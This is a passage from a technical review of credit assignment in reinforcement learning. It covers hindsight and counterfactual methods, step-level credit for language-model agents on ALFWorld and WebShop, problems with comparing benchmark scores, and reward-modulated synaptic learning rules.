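A(s,a) = E[ (1 − π(a|s) / h(a|s,G)) G ]

This average covers only trajectories in which the agent took a. The formula now divides by h, which is close to zero when an action leads to a return it seldom produces. With π = 0.5 and a true h of 0.05, the factor in front of G is −9, but it becomes −99 if the classifier estimates h as 0.005.

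The formula also requires that every possible return can follow every action. The coin flips violate this condition because tails on the first flip never leads to a reward of 1. The formula gives tails an advantage of 0 instead of −1/2, so the expected gradient is half its true size.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both versions on small diagnostic tasks, averaging over 100 runs. In one, the agent made a choice, passed through a short chain of states that looked the same whichever choice it made, and then received a reward or a penalty of 1. An actor-critic that bootstrapped from the ambiguous states could not learn the task. It could learn the task when it used full returns, but random rewards along the way impaired its learning. The version conditioned on states was the most robust to this noise. The version conditioned on returns did no better than the standard method, because it had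 to model the noise as well.

h is also hard to learn because it depends on the policy, which keeps changing. In *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, Schubert (2022) tested the state version on harder variants of these tasks and on a small version of Pong. With the exact hindsight distribution, it clearly outperformed the standard policy gradient on every task. A learned distribution did not keep up well with the changing policy, and training it on episodes from a different policy could make it worse. Giving the classifier the policy's current probabilities as a starting point helped.

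### COCOA: choosing the right outcome

The state version has another weakness, even when h is exact. *Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) proved that the method is equivalent to REINFORCE if every sequence of actions leads to a different state. In that case, a later state reveals everything the agent did. The hindsight probability is 1 for each action the agent took and 0 for each alternative, so every action appears essential.

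This happens in the coin example if the final state lists all 100 flips. The variance rises from 0.06 to 12.4, the same as for REINFORCE without a baseline. The same applies to language models, because their state contains every earlier token.

Their method, COCOA (counterfactual contribution analysis), asks whether the agent would still have obtained the same reward after a different action. It replaces the later state with a rewarding outcome u, which can be the reward itself or learned features of the object that produced it:

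w(s,a,u) = P(u|s,a) / P(u|s) − 1 = h(a|s,u) / π(a|s) − 1

An action that doesn't affect the chance of the outcome gets a coefficient of zero. The gradient estimate is unbiased if the coefficients are exact and u contains everything needed to predict the reward. Any further information in u about past actions tends to add variance. Meulemans and colleagues proved this for a single early decision and a single rewarded step at the end, and found the same pattern in simulations of a branching task. In the coin example without luck, using the reward as the outcome brings the variance back to 0.06, even if the state lists every flip.

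One test of COCOA used a one-dimensional track. The agent can pick up a key at the first step, then collects apples of varying value, and can finally use the key to open a door to a treasure. Because the state shows whether the agent has the key, hindsight credit assignment also credits picking up the key for every apple, and these irrelevant rewards obscure the key's contribution to reaching the treasure. With 100 steps between key and door and exact coefficients, COCOA solved the task almost immediately, while hindsight credit assignment barely improved on REINFORCE. COCOA also learned fastest when neural networks had to estimate the coefficients. As the distance grew, COCOA's performance stayed fairly stable, while every other method's performance fell.

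Using the reward as the outcome works less well if different objects give the same reward. When one kind of apple was worth as much as the treasure, this version of COCOA learned noticeably more slowly, but the version with learned features did not. Continuous rewards can cause the opposite problem, because if every state has its own reward value, the agent's actions can again be inferred from the reward. The classifier must also learn from the current policy's trajectories, and in the reward version it can use only the rewarded steps, which are few when the agent rarely succeeds.

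*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) lists COCOA among the methods that give no credit to actions without a causal effect, but can also fail to credit actions that have one. For example, if the policy always picks up the key, h and π are both 1, so the coefficient is 0 even though the treasure depends on the key. The advantage has the same limitation.

### Counterfactual credit assignment

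Mesnard and colleagues illustrate the problem of luck with a girl who joins a football game with strangers. She plays badly, but her team wins because a teammate is excellent. A policy gradient would reinforce her mistakes. An ordinary baseline can't prevent this, since she couldn't have known the teammate's ability beforehand. She knows it after the game, and her play didn't cause it, so a baseline can then take it into account.

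Let Φₜ be any information from the trajectory that is independent of the action at step t, given the state. The estimator is

∇J = E[ Σₜ zₜ (Gₜ − V(sₜ,Φₜ)) ]

This baseline adds no bias because Φₜ is independent of the action. If V is exact, the variance of Gₜ − V(sₜ,Φₜ) is never higher than that of Gₜ − V(sₜ). This guarantee applies to the advantage estimate but not to the whole gradient, whose variance also depends on the magnitude of the score vectors.

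Suppose that after the 100th flip, the environment adds noise with mean 0 and variance 1 to the reward. Each score has length 1/2, so this noise adds 1/4 to the variance for each logit, or 25 in total. No state-dependent baseline can remove it, because the noise comes after the last action. Even with a perfect value function, the agent would need to average 400 trajectories to bring the variance down to the gradient's squared length. A baseline that includes the noise removes all 25 units of this variance.

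The table compares the variance of several methods, assuming that all their predictions are exact and the first flip decides the reward.

| Method | Without luck | With luck |
|---|---|---|
| Constant baseline of 1/2 | 6.2 | 31.2 |
| Value of a state that records flip 1 | 0 | 25.0 |
| RUDDER, adding up all later payments | 0.06 | 25.1 |
| RUDDER, using only each action's own payment | 0.06 | 0.06 |
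| Hindsight ratio, final state shows only flip 1 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Hindsight ratio, final state shows every flip | 12.4 | 37.4 |
| Value of a state that records flip 1, plus the luck | 0 | 0 |

A later action can also count as luck when assigning credit to an earlier one. Suppose flip 100 decides the reward. Its result is independent of the other 99 flips, so their baselines can include it. This removes the variance of 6.2 that state-dependent baselines leave.

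Mesnard and colleagues train a network to extract Φₜ from the whole trajectory, with two objectives. Φₜ must help predict the return, but a classifier given Φₜ and the state must predict the action no better than one given the state alone. If Φₜ reveals the action, the baseline can include the action's effect, which is then subtracted along with the luck. In the extreme case, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing. A milder form of this leakage appeared in a one-step task, where the method was largely unaffected by random noise in the reward but did slightly worse when there was almost no noise, because it attributed part of the action's effect to chance.

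The main experiment used a small grid world with a key, ten apples and a door. In each episode, the apples were randomly set to be all worth 1 or all worth 10, and opening the door was worth 1. An agent that collects every apple but hasn't learned to use the key earns 10 or 100, so an ordinary baseline predicts the average, 55. The table shows the resulting advantage estimates.

| | Apples worth 10 | Apples worth 1 |
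|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline, agent uses the key | 46 | −44 |
| Ordinary baseline, agent does not use the key | 45 | −45 |
| Baseline that knows the apples' value, agent uses the key | 1 | 1 |
| Baseline that knows the apples' value, agent does not use the key | 0 | 0 |

With an ordinary baseline, luck changes the estimate by 90, while the key changes it by only 1. An actor-critic needed about 3 billion steps to learn to open the door 80 per cent of the time, but the counterfactual method learned quickly and consistently. It also outperformed both versions of hindsight credit assignment. When every apple was worth 1, the actor-critic and the counterfactual method both solved the task, but the hindsight methods still performed poorly, perhaps because of errors in their classifiers.

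In another task, the agent had to make choices in up to six kinds of room, and the rewards came later and in mixed order. The counterfactual method solved all six within 500 million steps. The actor-critic learned only the two with large rewards, even after 2 billion steps.

The method's weakness is that deciding what counts as luck is itself a credit assignment problem. In the coin example, the return is independent of flip 50 and could serve as its baseline, but an agent that knew this would already know that flip 50 earned nothing. The classifier has to learn this independence from data. Weak effects are the hardest to detect, so the baseline is probably most likely to include those by mistake.

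### Tests at larger scale

RUDDER has had the broadest test of these methods. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added it to PPO and trained on 52 Atari games for 200 million frames each, with three random seeds. RUDDER learned faster than PPO alone on 32 games and had the higher final score on 29. If the two were equally good, RUDDER would score higher on at least 29 games by chance about a quarter of the time. The gains were clearest on four games that the researchers selected for their delayed rewards, including Bowling, where RUDDER moved reward to the actions that steered the ball. The LSTM worked on chunks of 500 frames, so the experiment did not test credit assignment over whole long episodes.

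The evidence for hindsight credit assignment comes mostly from tasks with few states. Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues adapted it for deep networks in *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and tested it on Atari games. They left open how to learn the hindsight probabilities efficiently from limited data. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) points to another obstacle early in training, when the policy's actions may carry little information about the return. COCOA's published tests used small environments where researchers could calculate the true gradient. The tests of counterfactual credit assignment ran for billions of steps, but in simple grid worlds.

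Baselines with hand-picked extra information have worked in much larger systems. Mesnard and colleagues note that the agent that reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II had a baseline that took the opponent's private observations as input. Choosing the information by hand avoids the hardest part of the problem, because the designers already knew that it was independent of the agent's current action.

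Language-model versions of hindsight credit assignment also have to avoid estimating h exactly. According to *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026), an exact estimate would require extra continuations or a separate model. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) has the language model estimate the ratio itself after reading the successful outcome, while *GraphHCA* (2026) derives it from the chances of success before and after each action. Zhang cautions that knowing the outcome is not enough to show how much of it an action caused and how much was luck.

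## How is credit divided among the turns of a language-model agent?

GRPO gives every turn of an agent's trajectory the same advantage, so the useful turns of a failed attempt receive the same penalty as the mistake. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports the case of a search agent that had to identify three women from a programme about a disease and count how many shared a surname with an executive of a Pittsburgh nonprofit. The correct answer was 2. After six tool calls, the agent had found enough evidence to make that answer easy to predict. The seventh call searched a page about the episode for the surname, Bush, and found no match. The page was incomplete, but the agent concluded that none of the women had that name and answered 0.

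| | Call 1 | Call 2 | Call 3 | Call 4 | Call 5 | Call 6 | Call 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, if half the attempts succeed | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| TRACE's estimate | +2.31 | +0.10 | −1.32 | +0.09 | +0.35 | +0.98 | −4.05 |

The second row shows an estimate of how much each call made the correct answer more or less predictable. Five of the seven calls made it more predictable, two of them only slightly, and the last call caused most of the decrease. Most methods that try to fix this problem keep GRPO's advantage and add a local correction to it.

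### Comparing actions taken from the same state

GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimisation), which Feng, Xue and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a comparison of what happened after different visits to the same state. If several attempts at a household task reach the same room with the same objects in view, those visits form a group. The return from step t is γᵀ⁻ᵗ if the attempt succeeds at step T, and 0 if it fails. The local advantage and the final one are

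A_S = (Rₜ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

A = A_E + ωA_S

where A_E is GRPO's advantage and ω is a fixed weight.

The group mean is a baseline that changes with the state. Ignoring discounting, a failure from a state where half the visits succeed gets a local score of −1, while a failure from a state where 90 per cent succeed gets −3. A failed trajectory therefore gets its most negative local scores near the point where it left a promising path. Its earlier, useful actions still can't get positive local scores, because GiGPO scores each visit by its own final return. Those actions are reinforced only if they also appear in successful attempts.

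The usual tests are ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes GiGPO's original results, which used Qwen2.5 models. The 7-billion-parameter model's success rate was 90.8 per cent on ALFWorld with GiGPO, compared with 77.6 per cent with GRPO, and 75.2 per cent on WebShop, compared with 66.1 per cent. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 13.9 points on ALFWorld and 10.6 on WebShop. GiGPO needs no critic and no extra attempts, and computing the returns and advantages takes about half a second per training iteration.

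GiGPO needs states to recur. When Tao and colleagues tried it on search tasks, it averaged about 3 points below GRPO with both models they tested. A likely reason is that search agents seldom reach exactly the same state twice.

### Shrinking unreliable comparisons

A local comparison is also affected by luck later in the trajectory. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two WebShop attempts that correctly chose the same flavour of snack on the same page. The first finished the purchase in 8 steps. The second went through more pages and finished in 23, so its discounted return was smaller. GiGPO gave the same click an advantage of 3.33 in the first attempt and −1.51 in the second.

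AdaStep multiplies each state's local advantages by a weight w that depends on how reliable they are. Let A_S now be the return minus the group mean, without the division, and let A* be the true advantage. The best weight minimises the average squared error, E[(wA_S − A*)²]. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = E[A_S A*] / E[A_S²]

If the N visits to the state are independent, the numerator equals (N − 1)/N times the variance of Q across actions. The denominator equals (N − 1)/N times the variance of the returns. The common factor cancels, leaving

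w = Var[Q(s,a)] / Var[R]

Here w is the share of the variance in returns that comes from the choice of action. If the policy picks two actions equally often, and they lead to success 60 and 40 per cent of the time, the variance of Q is 0.01 and the variance of the returns is 0.25, so w is 0.04. With success rates of 90 and 10 per cent, w is 0.64. When w is near 0, the update falls back on GRPO's trajectory-level advantage. In the snack example, AdaStep's final advantages are 1.07 and 0.35.

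The formula is optimal only for the local estimate. AdaStep adds the result to GRPO's advantage, and the derivation does not show that the sum has the smallest error. The weight is also hard to estimate from a few attempts, so AdaStep calculates it only where the group contains at least two different actions with at least two returns each, and otherwise keeps the full local advantage. When Wang and colleagues replaced this default with the average weight, WebShop success fell from 82.4 to 77.0 per cent, slightly below GiGPO.

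With Qwen2.5-7B and three random seeds, AdaStep raised the success rate from GiGPO's 92.7 per cent to 97.7 on ALFWorld, and from 77.6 to 82.4 on WebShop. On ScienceWorld, where agents carry out simple science experiments in text, it gained 0.5 points. The largest gain, 9.4 points, was also on ScienceWorld, but with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Computing credit took about 1 per cent longer than with GiGPO.

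### What the outcome reveals about an action

HCAPO, the method in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, puts the successful final state into the model's prompt and measures how probable the model then finds each action it took. This requires a forward pass over the trajectory but no new text. The original hindsight method divides this hindsight probability by the action's ordinary probability, but HCAPO divides it by the average hindsight probability of all the actions in the trajectory:

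ρₜ = π_hind(aₜ) / mean of π_hind over the trajectory

It limits the ratio to a fixed range, multiplies it by the discounted return, standardises the result across the group and adds it to GRPO's advantage.

This substitution can reverse the ranking of actions. Suppose a routine action has probability 0.95 with or without knowledge of the outcome, while a decisive action's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4 when the outcome is known. The true ratios are 1 for the routine action and 2 for the decisive one. If these are the only two actions, HCAPO's ratios are about 1.4 and 0.6, so the routine action gets more credit. HCAPO limits the harm by setting negative hindsight corrections to zero in successful trajectories. In a failed trajectory the return is zero, so the ratio has no effect, and HCAPO could not have singled out the search agent's useful calls.

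With Qwen2.5-7B, HCAPO still outscored GRPO, reaching 91.4 per cent on ALFWorld and 73.8 on WebShop, against 77.6 and 66.1. Its WebShop trajectories also became shorter, averaging about 5.8 steps instead of 7.8. The hindsight pass took 8.3 per cent of training time. The GRPO scores come from the GiGPO paper, which used the same stated settings, and not from the same set of runs.

*GraphHCA* uses a closed formula to avoid the extra pass. For a successful outcome, the true hindsight ratio equals P(success|s,a) / P(success|s). If the environment is deterministic, the action leads to a single next state, s′. If the chance of success also depends only on the current state, the ratio becomes Φ(s′)/Φ(s), where Φ is the probability of success from a state. The credit is the logarithm of this ratio, log Φ(s′) − log Φ(s). In the earlier example, picking up a key raises the chance of success from 0.35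 to 0.7, so the ratio is 2 and the credit is about 0.69.

GraphHCA estimates Φ by merging identical states from eight attempts into a graph. Goals have a value of 1, failures have a value of 0, and every other state has 0.95 times the average value of the states that followed it. Credit is a change in value, much like a TD error, but the values come from visit counts instead of a trained critic. Unlike GiGPO, GraphHCA can reward a useful action in a failed trajectory if it led to a state from which other attempts succeeded. An action taken from a state visited only once gets no local credit.

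The method raised ALFWorld success from 71.1 to 95.7 per cent with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 73.4 to 96.9 per cent with a 7-billion-parameter one. On WebShop the gains were 17.2 and 7.0 points respectively. The extra computation took 0.062 per cent of each iteration. In an ablation, valuing each state by its best observed continuation instead of the average lowered ALFWorld success from 95.7 to 90.1 per cent, so the frequencies of different outcomes were useful information.

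### Measuring progress towards a known answer

TRACE doesn't need repeated states. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the initial model reads the transcript so far, and TRACE records the average log-probability, ℓ, that this copy gives to each token of the correct answer. The values in the table for the search agent appear to be changes in ℓ itself, because Tao and colleagues treat an answer as secured once the value passes −0.3. For training, they convert ℓ into a remaining gap, dₖ = −ℓₖ + ε, where ε is a small constant, and give the next call a credit of

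δₖ = log(dₖ / dₖ₊₁)

A call that halves the gap receives a credit of about 0.69, whatever the gap's size. Raising ℓ from −5.12 to −1.57 receives 1.18, while an equal rise from −10.66 to −7.11 receives only 0.41 because most of the gap remains. The credits add up to log(d₀/d_T), so an agent can't increase the total by adding useless calls.

A search may return only a link, which a later call then opens. TRACE therefore averages each call's credit with that of the next two calls, giving later calls less weight. This loses the exact cancellation but lets the search share the credit for what it led to. Looking too far ahead hurt performance. With the longest window tested, TRACE scored 28.9 per cent on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions over a fixed collection of documents, compared with 30.0 for GRPO.

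With the shorter window, TRACE reached 35.6 per cent on that benchmark with a 4-billion-parameter model. A 30-billion-parameter model improved from 36.4 per cent under GRPO to 42.6 per cent. The two models' averages over four search benchmarks rose by 4.5 and 5.6 points. TRACE requires running the frozen model over the partial transcripts, but not training a second network. Tao and colleagues say their controlled ablations were single runs, so small differences among them mean little.

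The method works only where developers know the correct answer and the answer is short. A software patch can be correct in many different forms, so the probability of one reference patch may be a poor measure of progress. TRACE also assigns blame to the call after which the answer became less predictable, even if the mistake was elsewhere. The search agent reasonably looked for the name but then drew the wrong conclusion from an incomplete page.

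### Do longer episodes benefit more?

More precise credit should matter more in longer trajectories, and Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Much, Then Where*. Their method, FACTOR, saves the environment's state at one or two points in each trajectory and runs four short continuations from each. It uses the results to train a small value network, whose TD errors give each action its own credit, and these credits add up to the trajectory's advantage. FACTOR then divides each action's credit among its tokens.

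FACTOR outperformed the baseline, SERL, which adjusts the weight of individual tokens but starts from one advantage for the whole trajectory. With Qwen2.5-7B and three seeds, FACTOR raised success from 89.8 to 92.0 per cent on ALFWorld, from 80.0 to 82.4 on WebShop and from 44.7 to 48.9 on ScienceWorld. It used 3.5 times as many environment interactions as SERL and took 25 per cent more time. With the same processor time, SERL was still 1.6 to 3.6 points behind.

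Ma and colleagues then divided the ALFWorld episodes from one seed by length:

| Actions in the episode | Share of episodes | Gain over SERL, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 18% | +0.4 |
| 6–10 | 34% | +1.4 |
| 11–20 | 31% | +3.4 |
| 21 or more | 17% | +5.6 |

The trend fits the theory, but the evidence is weak. The test set has 134 games, with about 23 in the group with the longest episodes, so that group's 5.6-point gain is little more than one game. The 0.4-point gain in the group with the shortest episodes is less than one game, which a simple count of games could not produce. Episode length also depends partly on how well the agent plays. The larger gain on ScienceWorld, which Ma and colleagues describe as the environment with the longest episodes, is better evidence because it held for all three seeds.

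Ma and colleagues also tested whether the credit had to go to the right action by shuffling the credits among the actions of each trajectory. Success fell by 4.0 points on ScienceWorld and 1.2 on ALFWorld, but did not fall on WebShop. FACTOR's gain on WebShop therefore may not come from identifying which action mattered.

### What reruns can measure and text logs cannot

None of these methods directly measures what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Zhang sets out when such a measurement is possible. Restore the exact situation before an action, run the original action a and an alternative a′, let each run continue to the end, and compare the rewards:

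Δ = E[ R(a) − R(a′) | same restored state ]

The average difference over reruns is an unbiased estimate of Δ if both branches use the same later policy, time limit, scoring rule and source of randomness. Δ depends on the alternative action and the later policy, so changing either can change its value.

For a coding agent, restoring the state means restoring files, running programs and other hidden parts of the environment, as well as the text given to the model. Even feeding the same text through the model again can introduce small differences, so Zhang recommends repeating identical branches to measure the noise. Reruns also take a lot of compute, because a trajectory may contain dozens of actions and each comparison can need hundreds of runs.

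Without reruns, a log may not show whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with two imaginary worlds that produce identical logs. Suppose a hidden condition is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent's action always matches it. This could happen if the agent saw a screenshot that the text log leaves out. Every attempt earns a reward of 1. The worlds differ only in what the other action would have earned:

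| Hidden condition | Action taken | Reward in the log | Reward for the other action, world A | Reward for the other action, world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In world A, action 1 always works and action 0 works half the time. In world B, the reverse is true. Choosing action 1 over action 0 therefore raises the expected reward by 1/2 in world A and lowers it by 1/2 in world B. The log contains the same text, actions and rewards in both worlds, so no method that uses only the log can distinguish them.

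The example depends on a hidden factor that affects both the action and the reward, so it does not rule out learning from ordinary training data. If a model samples its action from the same text that the credit method reads, the choice is random given that text, and average outcomes can show its effect as long as the model tries both actions. The problem returns when a method ignores part of what the agent knew. GiGPO and GraphHCA can do this because they may group visits with matching observations but different histories. For example, two agents may see the same stove when only one is carrying the pot it has already cooled. That history affects both what the agent does next and whether it succeeds.

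Two researchers independently coded the full text of 42 of the 69 papers in Zhang's survey and agreed on 88.5 per cent of the codes. In the final coding, 32 of the 42 methods tried to handle intermediate steps that are hard to check, but only 10 addressed hidden information. Zhang regards critics, language-model judges and similar scores as proxies until researchers check them against reruns or continuations. Ma and colleagues checked FACTOR's credit this way and found that its sign matched an independent estimate from 16 continuations 84 per cent of the time.

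### Why the gains cannot be ranked

Even scores for the same method, model and benchmark differ between papers. The table gives the success rates that four papers report for GRPO and GiGPO with Qwen2.5-7B.

| Paper | ALFWorld, GRPO | ALFWorld, GiGPO | WebShop, GRPO | WebShop, GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* | 77.6 | 90.8 | 66.1 | 72.8 |
| *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* | 77.6 | 90.8 | 66.1 | 75.2 |
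| Wang and colleagues | 80.5 | 92.7 | 66.1 | 77.6 |
| *GraphHCA* | 73.4 | 93.8 | 75.4 | 82.0 |

The first two papers both copied GiGPO's results from the original publication, yet they give different WebShop scores for it. HCAPO's score of 73.8 per cent is higher than one of these and lower than the other. It is also lower than the GRPO score in GraphHCA's table, although HCAPO's own comparison puts it 7.7 points above GRPO. Because the baseline scores differ this much, a larger reported gain may only mean that the baseline was weaker.

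The training and testing rules also differ. Some WebShop results use a limit of 15 steps and others 30. Many runs stop after 150 updates, but *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment* (GACA) trained its smaller ALFWorld model for 300 and reported the best checkpoint. Its reported score is therefore 96.9 per cent, from update 275, rather than the 92.2 per cent reached at update 150. Its error margins for ALFWorld come from testing one trained model three times, so they don't include the variation between training runs.

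ALFWorld also leaves little room for the methods to differ in score, since GLM-5.2, a much larger model, scored 96.4 per cent with prompting alone in Wang and colleagues' tests. Episodes in these comparisons are often short, too. HCAPO's WebShop agents took fewer than 8 steps on average, and in one set of 830 search attempts that Tao and colleagues analysed, the agent made about 4.5 tool calls per question.

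## How can a synapse learn from delayed reward using only local information?

Methods for language-model agents assign credit to each action, and backpropagation then determines which weights to change. A synapse has no equivalent of backpropagation, so it must learn from the signals that reach it, and the reward may come seconds after the activity that led to it. In the leading proposal, called a three-factor rule, the synapse keeps a fading trace of recent activity on its two sides, and a reward signal sent to many synapses at once turns that trace into a lasting change. This rule can be derived from REINFORCE, and experimenters have found traces of this kind in brain tissue. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether dopamine carries the reward signal the rule requires.

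### What "local" rules out

Backpropagation finds a neuron's share of an output error by multiplying the error by the weights between that neuron and the output. Portes, Schmid and Murray (2022), in *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*, point out that a biological neuron probably has no access to these weights. This is called the weight transport problem. In a recurrent network, where neurons feed back into one another, the exact update for one weight depends on all the others. Backpropagation through time also needs a record of the whole trajectory, because it sends errors from the end to the beginning.

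A local rule can use none of this, only what is available at the synapse itself and the broadcast signal.

The weight transport problem is especially clear in experiments with brain-machine interfaces. Monkeys can learn to move a cursor with signals recorded from their motor cortex, and experimenters can suddenly change how those signals control the cursor. The brain cannot immediately know the new output weights. Portes and colleagues note that a rule that relies on an estimate of those weights will then make biased updates, while a rule that tries random variations and keeps those that raise the reward will still follow the true gradient on average.

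### Deriving the rule for one noisy neuron

Take a neuron that either fires (y = 1) or stays silent (y = 0). Its inputs are xⱼ, its weights are wⱼ, and it fires with probability

p = σ(Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ)

The log-probability of its output is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to the summed input is y − p, and the derivative of the summed input with respect to wⱼ is xⱼ. The score is therefore

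zⱼ = (y − p) xⱼ

*Structural Credit Assignment with Coordinated Exploration* (Chung, 2022) uses this derivation to treat every neuron as a small reinforcement learner. The other neurons' weights affect the reward but don't appear in a given neuron's score, so the method works inside a large network for the same reason that REINFORCE needs no model of the environment.

If the reward arrives at the end of a trial, the synapse has to store its scores until then. It can do so with a single number that decays by a factor λ at each step:

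eⱼ(t) = λeⱼ(t − 1) + (y(t) − p(t)) xⱼ(t)

Δwⱼ = η (R − b) eⱼ(T)

Here η is the learning rate and b is the baseline. The three factors are the input, the neuron's deviation from its expected output, and the reward relative to the baseline. With λ = 1, the rule is exactly REINFORCE. With a lower λ, the trace fades and early activity gets less credit, as in the trace-based algorithms described earlier.

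Suppose an active input gives the neuron a 20 per cent chance of firing. The trace rises by 0.8 if the neuron fires and falls by 0.2 if it doesn't, so its average change is zero. A reward above the baseline then makes the neuron more likely to repeat what it did. Node perturbation has the same structure. It adds random noise ξ to the neuron's input, and the trace accumulates ξ times xⱼ.

*Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules* (Frémaux and Gerstner, 2016) describes R-max, the version for neurons that fire spikes in continuous time. The synapse has to compare the number of spikes the neuron fires with the number expected from the neuron's membrane voltage. The voltage is available locally, but it is uncertain whether real synapses balance actual and expected spikes precisely enough for the difference to average zero.

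Using only local information makes learning noisy. Chung compares the neurons to 99 townspeople who choose between two candidates for mayor by flipping coins, then judge their votes by how the economy does. A vote changes the result only if the other 98 are evenly split, which happens about 8 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the voter learns from noise. The rule is still correct on average, but it takes many trials to separate each neuron's effect from the noise.

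### When a wrong baseline causes bias

For policy gradients, a poor baseline adds noise but doesn't change the average update. This is not true of every three-factor rule. The average of a product equals the covariance of its two factors plus the product of their averages, so the mean weight change is

E[Δw] = η [ Cov(R, e) + (E[R] − b) E[e] ]

Frémaux, Sprekeler and Gerstner (2010), in *Functional Requirements for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, used this formula to compare learning rules. Only the covariance term contains information about whether activity at the synapse tends to go with higher reward.

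The second term is zero for the REINFORCE trace because that trace averages zero. A plain Hebbian rule strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. Its simplest trace multiplies input by output without subtracting the expected output, so the trace averages above zero and the second term generally remains.

For example, suppose a neuron has a constant input of 1 and fires in half of all trials. Each trial gives a reward of 1 or 0. The reward is 1 on 40 per cent of the trials in which the neuron fires and on 50 per cent of the others, so the mean reward is 0.45. Firing slightly lowers the chance of reward, so the weight should fall. The table gives the mean weight change for η = 1.

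| Baseline | REINFORCE trace, y − p | Hebbian trace, y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.025 | +0.200 |
| 0.35 | −0.025 | +0.025 |
| 0.40 | −0.025 | 0 |
| 0.45 (mean reward) | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| 0.55 | −0.025 | −0.075 |

A baseline only 0.05 too low stops the Hebbian rule from learning, and an even lower one strengthens the harmful connection. More trials don't help, because the average weight change is wrong.

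Chung notes that subtracting either the expected output or the expected reward is enough to make the average correct, and says that subtracting both gives the lowest variance. The claim about variance is a reasonable guide in a large network, where one neuron's activity is nearly unrelated to the reward, but it is not always true. It fails in the earlier example of the coin that landed heads 90 per cent of the time.

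Frémaux and colleagues tested the theory on five simulated neurons that received the same 50 input spike trains. In each one-second trial, the neurons had to reproduce five target spike trains, and a single reward at the end measured how closely their output matched the targets on average. The eligibility trace had a time constant of half a second, so activity at the start of a trial counted 14 per cent as much as activity at the end.

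R-STDP is a reward-modulated form of spike-timing-dependent plasticity. When the reward signal is positive, it strengthens a synapse if the input spike comes just before the neuron's own spike, and weakens it if the order is reversed. Both R-STDP and R-max learned the task when the reward signal averaged zero. Shifting that average by about a quarter of the reward's standard deviation was enough to stop R-STDP from learning, and a shift of about −0.4 standard deviations left its performance worse than before training. Positive shifts made the neurons fire too early and negative shifts made them fire too late, as expected if the Hebbian part of the rule dominated the weight changes.

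R-max also got worse with larger shifts, but lowering the learning rate and running 80,000 trials instead of 5,000 made up for it. The same changes barely helped R-STDP, because its problem was bias, not noise.

Learning several tasks at once makes the baseline harder to get right. If task A earns 0.7 on average and task B earns 0.5, a single running average settles near 0.6. The reward signal is 0.1 too high on every trial of A and 0.1 too low on every trial of B. R-STDP failed with two tasks when it used a single average, but learned at least 32 tasks with a separate average for each input pattern. R-max could learn without separate averages but did better with them. R-STDP also worked with a single average when tasks were practised one at a time in blocks of 500 trials, because the average had time to adjust.

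A brain that used R-STDP would therefore need a critic to predict the reward for each situation. R-STDP couldn't train that critic, because it works only when accurate predictions are already available. Frémaux and colleagues consider this a strong argument against R-STDP as a biological theory, unless the critic learns by some other rule.

### Miconi's recurrent network

Node perturbation avoids the bias but raises another locality problem. The synapse must distinguish the random perturbation from the neuron's ordinary input, even though both change the same voltage. One solution is to subtract a running average of the neuron's recent activity and treat any sudden deviation as the perturbation.

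An eligibility trace that simply adds up deviations of a neuron's activity from its running average fails when the reward comes only at the end of the trial. *Biologically plausible learning in recurrent neural networks reproduces neural dynamics observed during cognitive tasks* (Miconi, 2017) explains why. A positive perturbation raises the running average. When activity returns to normal, it is below this raised average, so the trace accumulates small negative values that cancel the original positive one.

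Miconi solves this by cubing each contribution before adding it to the trace. Suppose a perturbation contributes +1 and is followed by ten contributions of −0.1. The contributions sum to 0, but their cubes sum to 0.99. In a test, the resulting weight changes closely matched those of true node perturbation, apart from some distortion caused by the cubing. Without the cubing, the weight changes were essentially random.

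The main network had 200 neurons, all connected to one another, and its activity was close to chaotic. Each neuron received about three random perturbations per second. In one task, the network received two brief stimuli, 200 milliseconds apart, and had to signal whether they differed. The only feedback was a reward at the end of the one-second trial. Across 20 runs, the network took a median of 843 trials to reach 95 per cent correct. It had to retain information about the first stimulus for much longer than a single neuron's 30-millisecond time constant, and it did so through constantly changing patterns of activity.

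The rule is local, but the simulation also supplied a separate average reward for each combination of stimuli. The brain would need a critic to provide these averages. The cubed trace is not guaranteed to average exactly zero, so the separate averages may have prevented bias as well as reducing noise.

Miconi argues that even accurate averages would not make a plain Hebbian rule work in such a network. One perturbation can change the activity of the whole network for the rest of the trial, and may even lower the activity of the neuron it first excited. A Hebbian trace mostly records this later activity, while a perturbation-based trace records the event that caused it.

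### How long real traces last

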